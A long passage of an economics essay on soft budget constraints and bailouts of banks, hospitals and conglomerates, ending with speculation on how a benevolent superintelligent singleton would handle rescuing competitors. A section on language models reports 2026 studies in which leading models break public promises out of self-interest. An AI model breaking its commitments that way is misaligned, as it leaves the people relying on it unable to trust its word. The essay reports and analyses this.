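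To check whether all German banks had become more cautious, the researchers compared the savings banks with 877 banks that the change did not affect. At savings banks, the standard deviation of the return on assets, a measure of how much profits vary from year to year, fell from 0.23 to 0.16 percent. At the other banks it rose from 0.14 to 0.29 percent.

This comparison may exaggerate how much safer lending became overall. If a savings bank turned away a risky builder and a commercial bank lent to the builder instead, savings banks would look safer and the other banks riskier, but the builder would still have a loan. The improvement in the savings banks' own customers does not depend on this comparison, so it is more convincing.

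Investors seem to have taken the change seriously. In the weeks around the decision, the extra interest they demanded on savings banks' bonds over risk-free ones rose from 0.45 to 0.51 percentage points, while it fell slightly on other banks' bonds. The savings banks then relied less on creditors who would react to risk and more on deposits, which were still insured. Their budget constraints had become harder, but much of their money still came from depositors with little reason to monitor them.

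When the banks became more cautious, some local businesses lost their loans and others paid more for them. The riskiest customers were not necessarily bad borrowers, and may have included firms with the slow but valuable projects that hard budget constraints can stop. The fall in risky lending is therefore evidence that the banks were more disciplined, but not that the economy as a whole was better off.

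Larger banks might respond differently. Christa Hainz, an economist at the ifo Institute in Germany, has studied the Landesbanken, regional state banks that lost their guarantees under the same decision. Their credit ratings fell, their borrowing costs rose and their future profits became less valuable, so they had less to lose by failing. They could also keep issuing guaranteed bonds for four years. The charter-value argument for recklessness therefore applies especially strongly to them. An overseer that announces the end of rescues years in advance gives competitors time to adapt, but they can also use that time to gamble.

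### Hospitals whose owners take back the gains

An owner that covers a hospital's losses may also take away its gains. Duggan (2000), in *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending*, studied a change in how Californian hospitals were financed that aimed to improve medical care for the poor. The change gave hospitals extra money, so he could compare how public, non-profit and for-profit hospitals responded.

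The public hospitals ended up no better off. According to Kornai's summary, the local governments that owned them cut their own support by exactly as much as the programme paid and spent the money elsewhere. Private hospitals did benefit, with non-profit ones gaining about as much as for-profit ones.

Suppose a county hospital spends 100 and earns 90, and the county pays the remaining 10. If a new programme offers the hospital 6 for treating more poor patients, the county can reduce its payment to 4, which leaves the hospital with 100 as before. The hospital's managers therefore have no financial reason to respond to the offer. A private hospital that received the same 6 would keep it.

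Duggan concluded that the critical difference between public, non-profit and for-profit hospitals was the soft budget constraint of the public ones. Managers of non-profit hospitals responded to financial incentives just as readily as those of for-profit hospitals and were no more altruistic. This suggests that an overseer should not rely on a competitor's good intentions to replace discipline. But the study is better evidence about weak rewards than about carelessness, because Duggan tested how hospitals responded to extra money, not to the threat of closure.

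Owners do not always take back all the new money a hospital receives. Marginal Revolution's *The Impact of the Affordable Care Act* (2019) quotes a later study of California by Mark Duggan, Atul Gupta and Emilie Jackson, on the federally funded expansion of Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. A substantial share of the new money replaced local spending on care for the poor, but hospitals' revenue and profits still rose considerably, and government hospitals gained more than private ones. Patients used hospitals and emergency rooms much more and shifted from public hospitals to private and better-quality ones, but the study found no significant improvement in their health.

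Privatising a public hospital may harden its budget constraint, but it can also reduce low-income patients' access to care. SIEPR, Stanford University's institute for economic policy research, describes a study of nearly 260 privatisations of hospitals run by American state and local governments between 2000 and 2018. The newly private hospitals admitted fewer patients, and neighbouring hospitals took in most of those they no longer treated. But both the privatised hospitals and their neighbours admitted fewer low-income patients covered by Medicaid. The loss of access was greatest in poor areas and in areas where a few hospitals dominated the market.

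In some models, an overseer can let a competitor fail because rivals will serve its customers. The evidence from American hospitals suggests that rivals may do this for profitable customers but not for poor ones. An overseer that cares most about the poor would then still have a reason to rescue a failing hospital, even in a city with several others. But privatisation changes a hospital's aims as well as its chance of rescue, so it is hard to say how much of the loss came from a harder budget constraint.

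### Why hospitals are hard to let fail

Kornai thought rescuing a hospital is tempting partly because people feel the harm of a closure at once. Patients lose a doctor they know and may have to travel further in an emergency. The benefits of refusing a rescue, such as lower taxes and more careful spending at other hospitals, come later and are spread so thinly that hardly anybody notices them. The future patients who would get better care don't know they would benefit, so they can't protest.

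Kornai expected most doctors at a failing hospital to find work elsewhere, but thought they would still fight the closure out of sympathy for their patients. Doctors who protest are persuasive because the public tends to trust them and may fear that the local hospital will be next. Politicians want votes, but they may also share these feelings, and Kornai thought it one-sided to explain hospital rescues by vote-seeking alone.

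Kornai quotes a Norwegian health minister who said that the Labour Party complained about soft budget constraints and proposed a hospital reform when it was in government. Once in opposition, he said, it attacked the new government as soon as hospitals reported a crisis. The minister belonged to that new government, so he was not a neutral witness, but the incentive he described is plausible.

Kornai also described how patients press doctors to spend more, doctors press the hospital, and the hospital passes its debts to the local government, which turns to the central government. In Italy, the central government covered about 53 percent of the deficits that the regions accumulated in 1995–1999. Norway moved responsibility for hospitals from central to local government and back, but overspending continued throughout. Governments may therefore still be tempted to rescue hospitals after a reorganisation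 that only changes which public body pays.

Kornai guessed, from his reading of mostly American studies, that a hospital in trouble has a rather high chance of rescue if it is public, a modest chance if it is non-profit and a small chance if it is for-profit.

Kornai cited work by Karen Eggleston and Yu-Chu Shen, who found that softer budget constraints raise costs but also make it easier for hospitals to offer expensive, high-quality services. A hospital whose managers worry less about bankruptcy can do more for people who have nowhere else to go, and this may save lives. Kornai therefore rejected both a rule of always rescuing hospitals and a rule of never doing so. He wanted governments to judge each case separately and to remove managers whose negligence had contributed to the crisis.

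His position is humane, but it doesn't solve the commitment problem, because once a hospital is about to close, the merits of the case will often favour a rescue.

### Laboratory games

Laboratory experiments can separate the expectation of help from the other differences between a county hospital and a private one. But most test only part of the sequence of a threat to refuse help, a failure and a decision whether to help, and they provide no reliable figure for how often people carry out the threat.

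Füllbrunn and Neugebauer, in *Limited Liability, Moral Hazard, and Risk Taking*, studied what they call a safety net game, in which each player chooses how much risk to take and the group bears some of the losses. Players took more risk than people who bore their losses in full, but the difference was much smaller than theory predicts. Players behaved as if they felt responsible for the losses they imposed on others, but moral hazard gradually emerged as they repeated the game.

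This suggests that conscience can partly replace the fear of failure, at least for a while. It is also a reason to distrust short experiments, because Hungary's state firms had years to learn that the state would cover their losses, while a laboratory volunteer has perhaps an hour to learn to expect rescue.

Who provides the help may also matter. In another experiment, participants could spend money to make a loss less likely, and they spent less the better off they would be after a loss. But the researchers detected no moral hazard when the improvement came from another participant who had chosen to support them. Expected wealth was 5.5 percent higher and 37.3 percent less volatile.

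That result complicates Buchanan's suggestion that institutions could help the Samaritan escape the dilemma by keeping him from becoming personally involved. Recipients may take more care when they know that a particular person is paying, perhaps out of gratitude or shame. A ministry that pays under a general scheme would lose this advantage. But two people in a laboratory are very different from a government and a steelworks, and a director who feels grateful to the minister may still prefer not to lay anyone off.

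People who care a great deal about others sometimes make their help conditional. *Empathic Responsiveness* reports an experiment in which participants divided money between themselves and real welfare recipients. Among those who scored high on humanitarian and egalitarian values, the median offer was $5 to a recipient who appeared industrious and $1 to one who appeared lazy.

If competitors expected an overseer to behave like these donors, they would have a reason to work hard, even without a threat. But the donors faced an easier decision than an overseer does. They did not have to watch a hospital close, and their choice did not affect anyone who depended on the recipient. They also knew, or thought they knew, who was lazy. When a project fails, an overseer may not know whether to blame the manager or bad luck.

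### Language models as rescuers and competitors

Researchers have begun to run similar games with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Experiments that put a model in charge of rescuing competitors are as scarce as those that put a person in charge, but a few studies from 2026 examine how models allocate help, keep promises and respond to incentives.

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked people and 19 configurations of language models to allocate a kidney to one of two patients, only one of whom had engaged in harmful behaviour. Models that reason at length before answering chose the blameless patient 9.4 percent of the time, and other models did so 24.7 percent of the time. Both rates were far below the human rate. The models identified the other patient as more responsible, but many chose at random rather than base the choice on responsibility. This pattern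 was stronger in more capable models.

An overseer that allocated rescues in this way would give competitors little reason to behave well in order to earn its help. But a model might treat a badly run bank quite differently from a kidney patient. Many people think doctors should treat patients without judging how they fell ill, and the choice in the experiment could not deter anyone, because the harmful behaviour was in the past. It is also unclear whether models should copy human judgments here. *FairFund-Bench* (2026), a test in which models divide scarce money among people asking for financial aid, raises this question about the human tendency to penalise people whose need stems from their own mistakes or from addiction.

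An overseer must also be able to stick to what it announced. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that leading models easily break public promises out of self-interest. A caring overseer has a different commitment problem, because it breaks its promise for someone else's benefit. A model could scrupulously keep promises that go against its own interest and still break one when keeping it would hurt other people.

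How models would behave as competitors is no clearer. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, gave models a choice between a private reward and paying to uncover a danger that threatened another agent. The private reward was worth 0.35. Uncovering the danger produced a reward of 1 for the team, of which the model received a share α, but it cost the model an amount k. A self-interested model should therefore help only if

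α > 0.35 + k.

If k is 0.10, for example, the model needs a share of more than 45 percent, even though its help would benefit the team at any share.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed this rule closely, always helping when its share was just above the threshold and never when it was just below. Anthropic's Fable 5 helped in 97.9 percent of the cases where helping left it worse off, although it understood the payoffs perfectly. A competitor that behaved like Sol would need a reason to be careful, but one that behaved like Fable might not.

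But Fable was less generous in another version of the game, in which Malenfant let both agents act freely instead of scripting the partner's moves. There Fable helped 55.6 percent of the time when helping cost nothing extra, 5.6 percent of the time at a cost of 0.15, and never at a cost of 0.40. So a model that behaves selflessly in one setting may still need discipline in another.

Threats may also work differently on models than on people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) repeated, with language models, a human experiment in which players contribute tokens to a group and, in one version, can punish each other. The option to punish raised people's contributions in the final round by about twelve tokens but lowered the models' contributions by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. Making the models larger did not change this.

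These results may be consistent with Sol's precise response to incentives. Malenfant's models could calculate their payoffs from the rules, whereas in the punishment game they had to anticipate what other players would do. Under a hard budget constraint, a competitor likewise has to predict whether the overseer will carry out its threat. If AI-run firms were poor at predicting this, even a credible threat might not discipline them, though they could presumably learn from seeing other firms close.

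### Overseers with somebody above them

The German guarantees ended because the European Union ordered it. The German government did not have to convince savings banks of its own resolve, and it could not easily restore the guarantees when a bank got into trouble. The experiment is good evidence of how competitors respond once they believe that rescues will end, but not of whether an overseer can make them believe it unaided, as Bostrom's singleton would have to do because it would have no higher authority to bind it.

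These overseers also did not back every competitor. Gropp and colleagues could compare savings banks with banks that the guarantee had never covered, and Duggan could compare public hospitals with private ones. If one overseer could rescue everybody, researchers would have no such comparison group and, more importantly, competitors would have no rivals that could still fail. German savings banks did not compete with each other, because each served its own area, so Gropp and colleagues measured how a bank lends under a guarantee, not how hard it tries to beat another guaranteed bank.

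The Swedish municipalities borrowed only perhaps a fifth more when they expected a rescue. Their central government had a limited budget, and local voters and lenders could object to reckless borrowing. Borrowing might rise more under a richer overseer, especially if lenders knew it could always repay them.

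## Case histories of banks and conglomerates that authorities tried to let fail

The natural experiments measured how competitors behave when they expect a rescue or stop expecting one. Case histories cover what the overseer does, first when it warns that it will not pay for a rescue and then when a large competitor is days from collapse.

### How often authorities rescue banks

*Should the Functions of Monetary Policy and Banking Supervision Be Separated?* (Goodhart and Schoenmaker, 1995) surveys 104 bank failures in many countries. Of those banks, 73 (about 70 percent) were rescued and 31 were liquidated.

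For that figure, Goodhart and Schoenmaker counted a bank as rescued if another bank took it over, although a takeover can leave the old owners with nothing and the old managers without jobs. Takeovers featured in 40 of the 90 failures covered by an earlier version of the survey, and 22 needed no outside money.

The sample also leaves out many small banks, which authorities can close with little risk to others, so the true share of rescues was probably lower. The best-known large institutions that authorities let fail were the Bank of Credit and Commerce International and the American investment firm Drexel Burnham Lambert. Both had few ties to the rest of the financial system, so their collapse threatened few other firms.

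Taxpayers paid for more of the rescues over time, which Goodhart and Schoenmaker linked to growing competition between banks. A central bank could once persuade a small club of banks to share the cost of saving a member. Deregulation and foreign entrants broke up these clubs, and banks became less willing to pay for a rival's survival, so rescues continued with more public money.

In *Banking-Crisis Interventions Across Time and Space*, Metrick and Schmelzing (2021) collected 1,946 interventions in 143 countries, going back to the Roman Empire. They found that interventions had become more frequent since at least the late seventeenth century and peaked after the 1970s. Because they counted interventions and not failures, we can't tell from their data whether a failing bank has become more likely to be rescued.

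Whether authorities let a bank fail seems to depend on how many banks are in trouble. According to *On the resolution of banking crises*, a Bank of England study, authorities facing a single failure usually look for a private buyer and pass losses to shareholders, managers and sometimes uninsured creditors. In most recent system-wide crises, governments guaranteed all deposits, which is the pattern the theory calls "too many to fail".

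Famous cases can show how a threat to let a firm fail broke down, but not how often such threats work. A bank that takes fewer risks because it fears closure never becomes a case. Nobody can rerun a crisis with the opposite decision, and failures in the same month are closer to one observation than to several.

### Korea and the break-up of Daewoo

From the 1960s, the Korean government shared the risks of private industry by channelling loans through state-owned banks and guaranteeing repayment to foreign lenders. Family-controlled conglomerates called chaebol grew large on this credit, and many lenders came to think the biggest were too big to fail. By the end of 1997, the 30 largest owed more than five times their equity.

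Several mid-sized South Korean conglomerates, or chaebol, collapsed in 1997, beginning with the steelmaker Hanbo in January. Foreign banks stopped renewing short-term loans to Korea, and in December the government accepted an international rescue of about $58 billion, led by the International Monetary Fund. The government then told the conglomerates to cut their debts.

Most of the largest groups did so, but Daewoo went on expanding with borrowed money. Its founder, Kim Woo-choong, may have thought no government would dare to close it. He may also have had little choice, since Daewoo needed new loans to repay old ones. In July 1999 its creditors gave it more time and more money. In August they gave up, took control of twelve of its companies and began to break up the group. Estimates of its debts ranged from about $50 billion to $80 billion.

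Daewoo's founder, Kim Woo-choong, lost his conglomerate and fled abroad. A Korean court later sentenced him to prison for fraud, though he received a pardon. Foreign lenders accepted about 40 cents on the dollar. Daewoo Motor laid off some 1,700 workers in 2001, and General Motors bought much of the business the following year.

The government was gentler with savers. Many Koreans had put money into investment funds that held Daewoo bonds, and the government arranged for those who waited six months to get back 95 percent of the bonds' value. It also put public money into the firms that ran the funds. So Daewoo's owner and foreign creditors bore heavy losses, while the state absorbed much of what households would have lost.

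Other conglomerates could not draw a clear lesson from Daewoo's collapse. They reduced their debts, but the government had ordered them to, so the reductions don't show how much they feared the same fate. In 2001 a state bank began buying the maturing bonds of troubled companies, including the chipmaker Hynix, which had belonged to the Hyundai group. State-owned banks also rescued Daewoo's former shipbuilding business in 2015 and again in 2017.

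Huang and Xu contrasted Korea with Taiwan, which came through the 1997 crisis much better. In *Financial institutions and the financial crisis in East Asia* (1999), they argued that soft budget constraints helped create the conditions for the crisis, because bad projects continued and bad loans built up. Korea's big groups relied on credit that the government or a main bank coordinated. Finance in Taiwan was more dispersed, which makes a second round of lending harder to arrange.

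Maskin and Xu explain how bad loans lead to a crisis in a related model by Huang and Xu. When banks close bad projects, everybody can see which banks backed them, so a sound bank that runs short of cash can borrow from other banks. If nobody closes bad projects, lenders can't tell sound banks from weak ones and charge them all the same high interest rate.

Suppose 60 percent of banks are sound and will repay a loan in full, while the rest will repay only half of what they borrowed. A lender that can identify a sound bank could charge no interest and break even. A lender that cannot tell them apart needs sound banks to repay x for each unit lent, where

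0.6x + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.

That gives x = 1.33, or 33 percent interest. If a sound bank's own investments earn only 20 percent, it cannot afford the loan, so rescuing its weak competitors may cause it to fail. Depositors who foresee this will withdraw their money early, which can start a run on other banks.

The comparison between Taiwan and Korea is suggestive at best. Taiwan had larger currency reserves for its size and its companies borrowed less, but the state still owned many of its banks. Those banks were also unhealthy. Bad loans were an estimated 26 percent of lending in Taiwan in 1997–98, against 35 percent in Korea during its crisis. The estimated public cost was 12 percent of a year's output in Taiwan and 28 percent in Korea.

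### Lehman Brothers and AIG

In March 2008 the US Federal Reserve lent about $29 billion to help JPMorgan Chase buy Bear Stearns, a failing investment bank. Six months later a larger investment bank, Lehman Brothers, was running out of cash. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson told the heads of Wall Street's main banks that the government would not put money into a deal. Barclays wanted to buy Lehman, but British regulators would not let it skip the required shareholder vote. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on 15 September.

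The refusal to rescue large firms lasted about a day. On 16 September the Federal Reserve agreed to lend $85 billion to AIG, an insurer that had sold banks protection against losses on mortgage investments. The government took nearly 80 percent of the company in return.

Paulson and Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chairman, later said they had no legal way to save Lehman. The Fed could lend only against adequate collateral. By their account, AIG could pledge valuable insurance businesses, while Lehman had too little to pledge and no buyer to back it.

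The economist Laurence Ball disputed this in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2018). After reconstructing Lehman's finances, he concluded that it had enough collateral for the loan it needed. He also found no evidence that officials had examined the question before deciding. In his view they gave in to political anger over bailouts and underestimated the damage a bankruptcy would do.

Bernanke's statements at the time give Ball some support. About a week after the bankruptcy, he told Congress that investors had had time to prepare for it, and he did not say that the law had prevented a rescue. He later said he had been deliberately vague because admitting that the central bank was powerless could have deepened the panic.

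The dispute affects whether Lehman is evidence that an overseer can refuse a rescue. If Ball is right, officials chose to let a giant firm fail and then could not bring themselves to do it again. Bernanke's account is that the law stopped them from helping, in which case Lehman's failure is little evidence of whether they could have refused a rescue they were free to make.

Lehman's shareholders lost everything, and its unsecured lenders waited years to recover part of their money. Customers of its New York brokerage eventually got all their assets back. Many employees lost their jobs, though Barclays took on thousands. At AIG, shareholders lost most of their stake, but the banks that had bought its protection received full value. The government eventually made a profit on AIG, but the rescue may still have done harm by leading other firms to expect the same help.

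A money-market fund that had lent to Lehman could no longer repay its investors in full, and investors in similar funds rushed to withdraw their money. The Treasury guaranteed those funds within days. By early October, Congress had approved $700 billion for the financial system, and the G7 finance ministers had promised to prevent the failure of any systemically important institution.

In the worked example, one refusal made up for its losses after two projects, provided that it convinced every future manager that they would not be rescued. Lehman's failure may have convinced managers of the opposite, because it showed them how far the authorities would go to avoid such pain. A refusal that ends in a general guarantee could leave budget constraints softer than before.

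Inconsistent policy may have caused some of this damage. The economist John Taylor pointed out that lending between banks deteriorated much more after officials went to Congress, about a week after Lehman failed, than on the day of the failure. He blamed confusion about who would get help and on what terms. The same officials had helped Bear Stearns, refused Lehman and then helped AIG, so investors had no rule for predicting who would be rescued.

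### Making creditors pay

When Mayes reviewed the crisis in *Banking Crisis Resolution Policy* (2009), countries still handled weak banks differently. Over the next few years, many adopted a common approach called resolution, in which a regulator takes over a failing bank, keeps its essential services running and makes its owners and creditors bear the losses. Large banks must prepare plans for their own resolution, sometimes called living wills.

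The main tool is bail-in, which makes creditors absorb losses. Suppose a bank has assets of 100, with 80 from depositors, 12 from bondholders and 8 from shareholders. It then loses 12. The shareholders lose their 8 and the bondholders lose 4. The regulator converts the remaining 8 of bonds into shares, so the bank can open the next morning with assets of 88, deposits of 80 and new owners.

Bail-in makes it easier for the overseer to refuse a bailout because the choice is no longer between paying for a rescue and closing the bank. But the overseer must still be willing to impose losses on bondholders, who might be pension funds, other banks or elderly savers.

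European Union law has required bail-in since 2016. A government generally may not use public money to resolve a bank until its owners and creditors have absorbed losses worth 8 percent of its balance sheet. Authorities have repeatedly found ways around this requirement, partly because they fear a wider panic.

In June 2017, European authorities applied the new resolution rules to Banco Popular in Spain. They wrote down its capital instruments, and Banco Santander bought the bank. The ECB (2018) counted this as the first successful test of the rules. Later that month, the authorities decided that resolving two Italian banks, Veneto Banca and Banca Popolare di Vicenza, was not necessary in the public interest. Italy liquidated them under its own insolvency law. The legal entities closed, but taxpayers paid almost €5 billion to the acquirer of the banks' healthy business, and the government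 also offered guarantees. Shareholders and junior bondholders took losses, but senior bondholders did not.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank lent to technology start-ups and held their cash. It had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. In March 2023 it announced a loss on some of them, and customers withdrew $42 billion in a day. Insurance covered only the first $250,000 in each account, and more than 90 percent of the bank's deposits were above that limit.

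Regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday, 10 March 2023, and said uninsured depositors would receive part of their money the following week and a claim for the rest. American law generally required the deposit insurer to choose the cheapest way of handling a failure, which would have left those depositors with losses. On Sunday morning Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen ruled out a bailout of the bank's owners. That evening the government invoked an exception for risks to the whole financial system and protected every depositor.

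The government kept its word about the owners. Shareholders lost everything, the parent company's bondholders took losses, and the senior managers lost their jobs. The uninsured depositors, many of them companies with finance departments, lost nothing. Regulators later charged the cost of protecting them to the failed bank's surviving competitors, mainly large banks.

It is unclear what depositors elsewhere learned. Many moved their money from regional banks to the largest ones, which they would have had no reason to do if they had all concluded that the government would protect everyone. First Republic, another Californian bank, failed on 1 May after losing about $100 billion in deposits. Depositors may have seen the biggest banks as certain of rescue and smaller ones as risky.

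Moral hazard may not have caused the failure. In *Much Money, Little Capital, and Few Reforms*, Angeloni, Claessens and colleagues (2025) attribute the turmoil of 2023 partly to years of low interest rates and central banks' bond purchases. Managers who misjudged interest rates might have made the same mistake even with no hope of rescue.

### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, had suffered years of scandals and losses. On 15 March 2023 the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, and the central bank said that Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements, and they offered it cash if it needed any. Customers kept withdrawing money. On 19 March the government announced that UBS, a larger rival, would buy Credit Suisse for about 3 billion francs. The state guaranteed up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses, and the authorities made about 200 billion francs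 of emergency loans available.

FINMA had a resolution plan ready that weekend. It would have cancelled the existing shares, then converted more than 50 billion francs of bonds into new shares. Finance Minister Karin Keller-Sutter said that using the plan would probably have set off an international financial crisis. Officials also doubted that new capital would bring customers back, because the bank had enough capital on paper but was short of trust and cash. Lawyers warned that American investors might challenge the conversion of their bonds.

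An international review by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation, nevertheless found the general approach workable. Nobody can be sure, because no country had ever used bail-in on a bank of that size. When officials have until Monday morning to decide, an untested plan will usually look riskier than a merger. If they choose the merger, the plan will still be untested when the next bank fails.

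Credit Suisse's shareholders received UBS shares worth a small fraction of what their own had once been worth. FINMA also wrote off about 16 billion francs of AT1 bonds, which pay high interest because a bank can cancel them in a crisis. Shareholders normally lose everything before bondholders lose anything, so the AT1 investors were furious that shareholders had kept 3 billion francs. UBS gave up the state's guarantee in August 2023, and taxpayers lost nothing. UBS announced about 3,000 redundancies in Switzerland.

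Investors who lost money have been contesting these decisions ever since. A Swiss court cancelled FINMA's write-off in October 2025, but it was unclear whether UBS would have to pay (Clancy and Wilkes, *UBS and the legal labyrinth of Credit Suisse's AT1 debt*, 2025). The case was still pending a year later. In July 2026 an American appeals court rejected a suit by AT1 investors against Switzerland, ruling that the country had acted as a regulator, not as a private market participant (Corriere del Ticino, *AT1 Credit Suisse, respinto negli USA il ricorso contro la Confederazione*, 2026).

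The Swiss Supreme Court has mostly sided with the government. It upheld the use of emergency powers and dismissed a claim for damages in a ruling that Feller and Frey discuss in *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger* (2026). In October 2026 it also ruled that the finance ministry could lawfully cut or cancel bonuses for Credit Suisse's top three levels of management, according to *Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut* (2026). A lower court had allowed the government only to suspend the bonuses during the rescue. The journalist Michael Heim observed in Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026) that suspension alone would have had no lasting effect.

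If the courts uphold the penalties, an overseer can save a bank and still punish the people who ran and financed it for its failure. If investors get their 16 billion francs back, buyers of such bonds elsewhere may conclude that a bail-in can be reversed in court.

Switzerland is also trying to make UBS less likely to need help. UBS owns large foreign subsidiaries and can finance part of its stake in them with debt. If the parent had borrowed 40 to finance a subsidiary worth 100 and the subsidiary became worthless, the parent would still owe the 40. A requirement to finance 90 percent with shareholders' money would reduce that debt to 10, so the parent could sell or abandon a failing subsidiary with less danger to itself.

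The Swiss government wanted a 100 percent capital requirement for UBS's foreign subsidiaries, but in September 2026 the upper house of parliament voted 29 to 16 for 90 percent, according to trend.at's *UBS-Niederlage in Kapitalstreit in Schweizer Parlament* (2026). UBS estimated that this would add about $16 billion to its capital requirement, EconoTimes reported in *Swiss Lawmakers Advance 90% Capital Proposal for Foreign Subsidiaries* (2026). A committee of the lower house narrowly backed the same figure on 24 November, Bilanz reported in *Nationalratskommission bestätigt dickeren UBS-Kapitalpuffer* (2026). The full chamber votes next.

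### When no rival is left

More capital would let UBS absorb larger losses, but the government would still need a plan for losses that exceeded that capital. In 2023 the government could turn to UBS, a strong domestic rival, to take over Credit Suisse. UBS now has no Swiss rival of comparable size that could take it over. A rescue by merger can therefore remove the competitor that would have allowed the government to refuse the next bailout.

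British steel offers a recent parallel outside banking. In September 2024 Tata Steel shut its last blast furnace at Port Talbot in Wales. The government accepted the closure and the loss of more than 2,000 jobs, though it had agreed to put £500 million towards a replacement electric furnace. That left Scunthorpe, in northern England, as the only British plant still making steel from iron ore.

In the spring of 2025, the Scunthorpe steelworks' Chinese owner, Jingye, prepared to close its furnaces. Parliament met on a Saturday in April and that day passed a law letting ministers take control of the plant. Ministers cited national security and about 2,700 jobs, so the absence of another producer was only part of their reasoning. Jingye lost control, the workers stayed on, and the government began paying to keep the furnaces lit.

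## Which motives for rescue a benevolent superintelligence would keep

The British ministers who took control of the Scunthorpe steelworks answered to voters and had a limited budget. A superintelligence that governed the world might face neither constraint, so some of the reasons governments rescue competitors might not apply to it. Economists have studied those reasons closely, and philosophers have debated whether one authority should govern the world, but hardly anybody has written about soft budget constraints under a superintelligence. Any answer therefore has to be extrapolated from ministries and banks, which are very different overseers.

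### What a single overseer could prevent

Bostrom thought a singleton could solve coordination problems that independent powers might never solve. He listed arms races, a scramble for space, and extreme inequality, in which one group gains a decisive technological lead and takes enormous resources for itself. He also feared harmful kinds of evolution, because selection favours whatever spreads best, which may not be anything people value. A singleton could change which traits succeed. In *Superintelligence* (2014), for example, he described how digital minds able to copy themselves quickly could multiply until each had barely enough to live on.

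Some supporters of a benevolent superintelligence compare it to a gardener. If two haulage firms compete on price and one cuts costs by making its drivers skip their rest, the other has to do the same or lose customers. Both firms end up with about the same trade as before, but with exhausted drivers. Neither can stop alone without losing customers, but a superintelligence with authority over both can forbid the practice.

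That argument is about ruinous competition, and it leaves open how much rivalry would remain. Bostrom's singleton could allow a good deal of rivalry. He suggested that a superintelligent singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing a few background conditions such as security. It might even increase the diversity inside it by using evolutionary algorithms, which generate many variants and keep the most successful. But these algorithms discard the variants that do badly, and if the variants are firms or communities, a caring singleton, like the gardener, may not want to discard them.

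### Why critics want more than one authority

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) calls the choice between one superintelligent system and many "a real dilemma". Several systems would serve people with different interests, and competition between the systems would be hard to predict and could end very badly for some humans. A single system would have absolute power over humanity, which somebody would be tempted to abuse. The book suggests that the several systems might share their models of the world and negotiate a common utility function, which is a measure of which outcomes are better.

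A deal like that would make conflict less likely, but it could also soften budget constraints. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, dispersed lenders impose discipline because they can't share what they know. If several superintelligences pooled their knowledge and their aims, a failing competitor would in effect face a single rescuer again.

The Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, has published a case against world government that stresses "foot voting", the freedom to leave a badly run place for a better one. A world government would leave people nowhere else to go and undermine competition between jurisdictions. At worst, it could become a tyranny that nobody could escape.

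A singleton that contained many self-governing communities could preserve foot voting among them, but rescuing those communities might make foot voting less effective. Suppose a fifth of a town's residents leave and take a fifth of its tax revenue with them. The council then has to cut spending or make the town more attractive. If the singleton replaces the lost revenue, the council can ignore the departures.

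The economist Robin Hanson raises a different worry in *Will World Government Rot?*, where he compares systems that decay with systems that renew themselves. Large software systems become tangled until somebody replaces them, legal codes grow more complex and harder to change, and empires fall. Older firms don't seem to fail more often than young ones, but they grow more slowly. Biospheres and industries with many different firms keep accumulating improvements. Hanson leaves open which group global governance belongs to.

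In Hanson's examples of renewal, the parts often don't last. Organisms die while the biosphere adapts, and old firms slow down while the industry around them improves. Hanson doesn't discuss bailouts there, but the comparison suggests how they could do harm. An overseer that kept every ageing firm alive, using resources that newcomers needed, might make the whole industry slow down as a single old firm does.

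These are loose analogies. A superintelligence might be able to redesign itself far more thoroughly than a ministry or an empire, and Bostrom warned against assuming that a singleton would be as rigid and unimaginative as a large human bureaucracy. But Hanson argues in *Dangers of Competent Governance* that competence brings its own problem. He suggests that weak government may have been a big reason cultures competed in the past. Stronger government could let places function with much less competition, so their cultures might adapt less and drift further into dysfunction. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he added that the most worrying possibility was a capable world government with bad values.

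A benevolent superintelligence escapes that last danger by definition. It doesn't escape the loss of competition, because good values are no substitute for rivals.

Even so, rivalry has some benefits that rescues would preserve. In Bostrom's account, technology from abroad and reformers encouraged by more successful neighbours help correct a badly run state. Communities could still learn from each other in these ways if none could fail, though rescues would weaken correction most where leaders did not want to learn.

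### The motives that might disappear

Maskin and colleagues listed six motives for rescue, and corruption looks the easiest for a superintelligence to drop. A failing firm has little to offer an overseer that could already tax everything the firm owns. But the people who build or direct the superintelligence might still want favours, and bribing them could work as well as bribing a minister does now.

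Political gain might also disappear as a motive, because a singleton that nobody can overthrow doesn't need to win support. Kornai wrote that politicians fight hardest for hospitals run by members of their own party, and he cited an Italian study by Massimo Bordignon and Gilberto Turati in which such ties significantly softened the budget constraints of public hospitals. He thought Hungary's large hospital bailouts had followed the same pattern. Dictators don't need to win elections, but they need generals and officials, and may protect firms that matter to those people.

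The motive would return if people decided what the singleton did. Bostrom allowed that its inhabitants or their elected representatives might choose its goals and actions. Politicians would then have the same reasons to tell a superintelligence to save a factory as they have to tell a ministry to do so.

Fear for reputation is harder to rule out as a motive. Guriev (2018), in *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism*, argues that this fear helps explain why governments fail to privatise badly performing state firms. The bureaucrats who supervise the firms prefer to keep them afloat and gamble on a recovery, because privatising them would mean recognising the loss and admitting their own failure. A superintelligence that nobody could dismiss would have less to fear from admitting a mistake.

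But the superintelligence might run the economy through thousands of lesser AIs and replace any whose firms collapsed. Those AIs could then have the same reason as Guriev's bureaucrats to keep rescuing firms, depending on whether they want to stay in their posts or care only about the superintelligence's aims.

A superintelligence might also be less conflicted than a human politician. Kornai linked broken promises partly to conflicting motives within one person. A health minister who wants both to control spending and to save a hospital may announce one policy and then follow the other. An overseer with settled preferences wouldn't waver like this, but it could still reverse its decision. The lender in Dewatripont and Maskin's model has perfectly consistent preferences and still funds a poor project once it is half finished.

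### The motives that would remain

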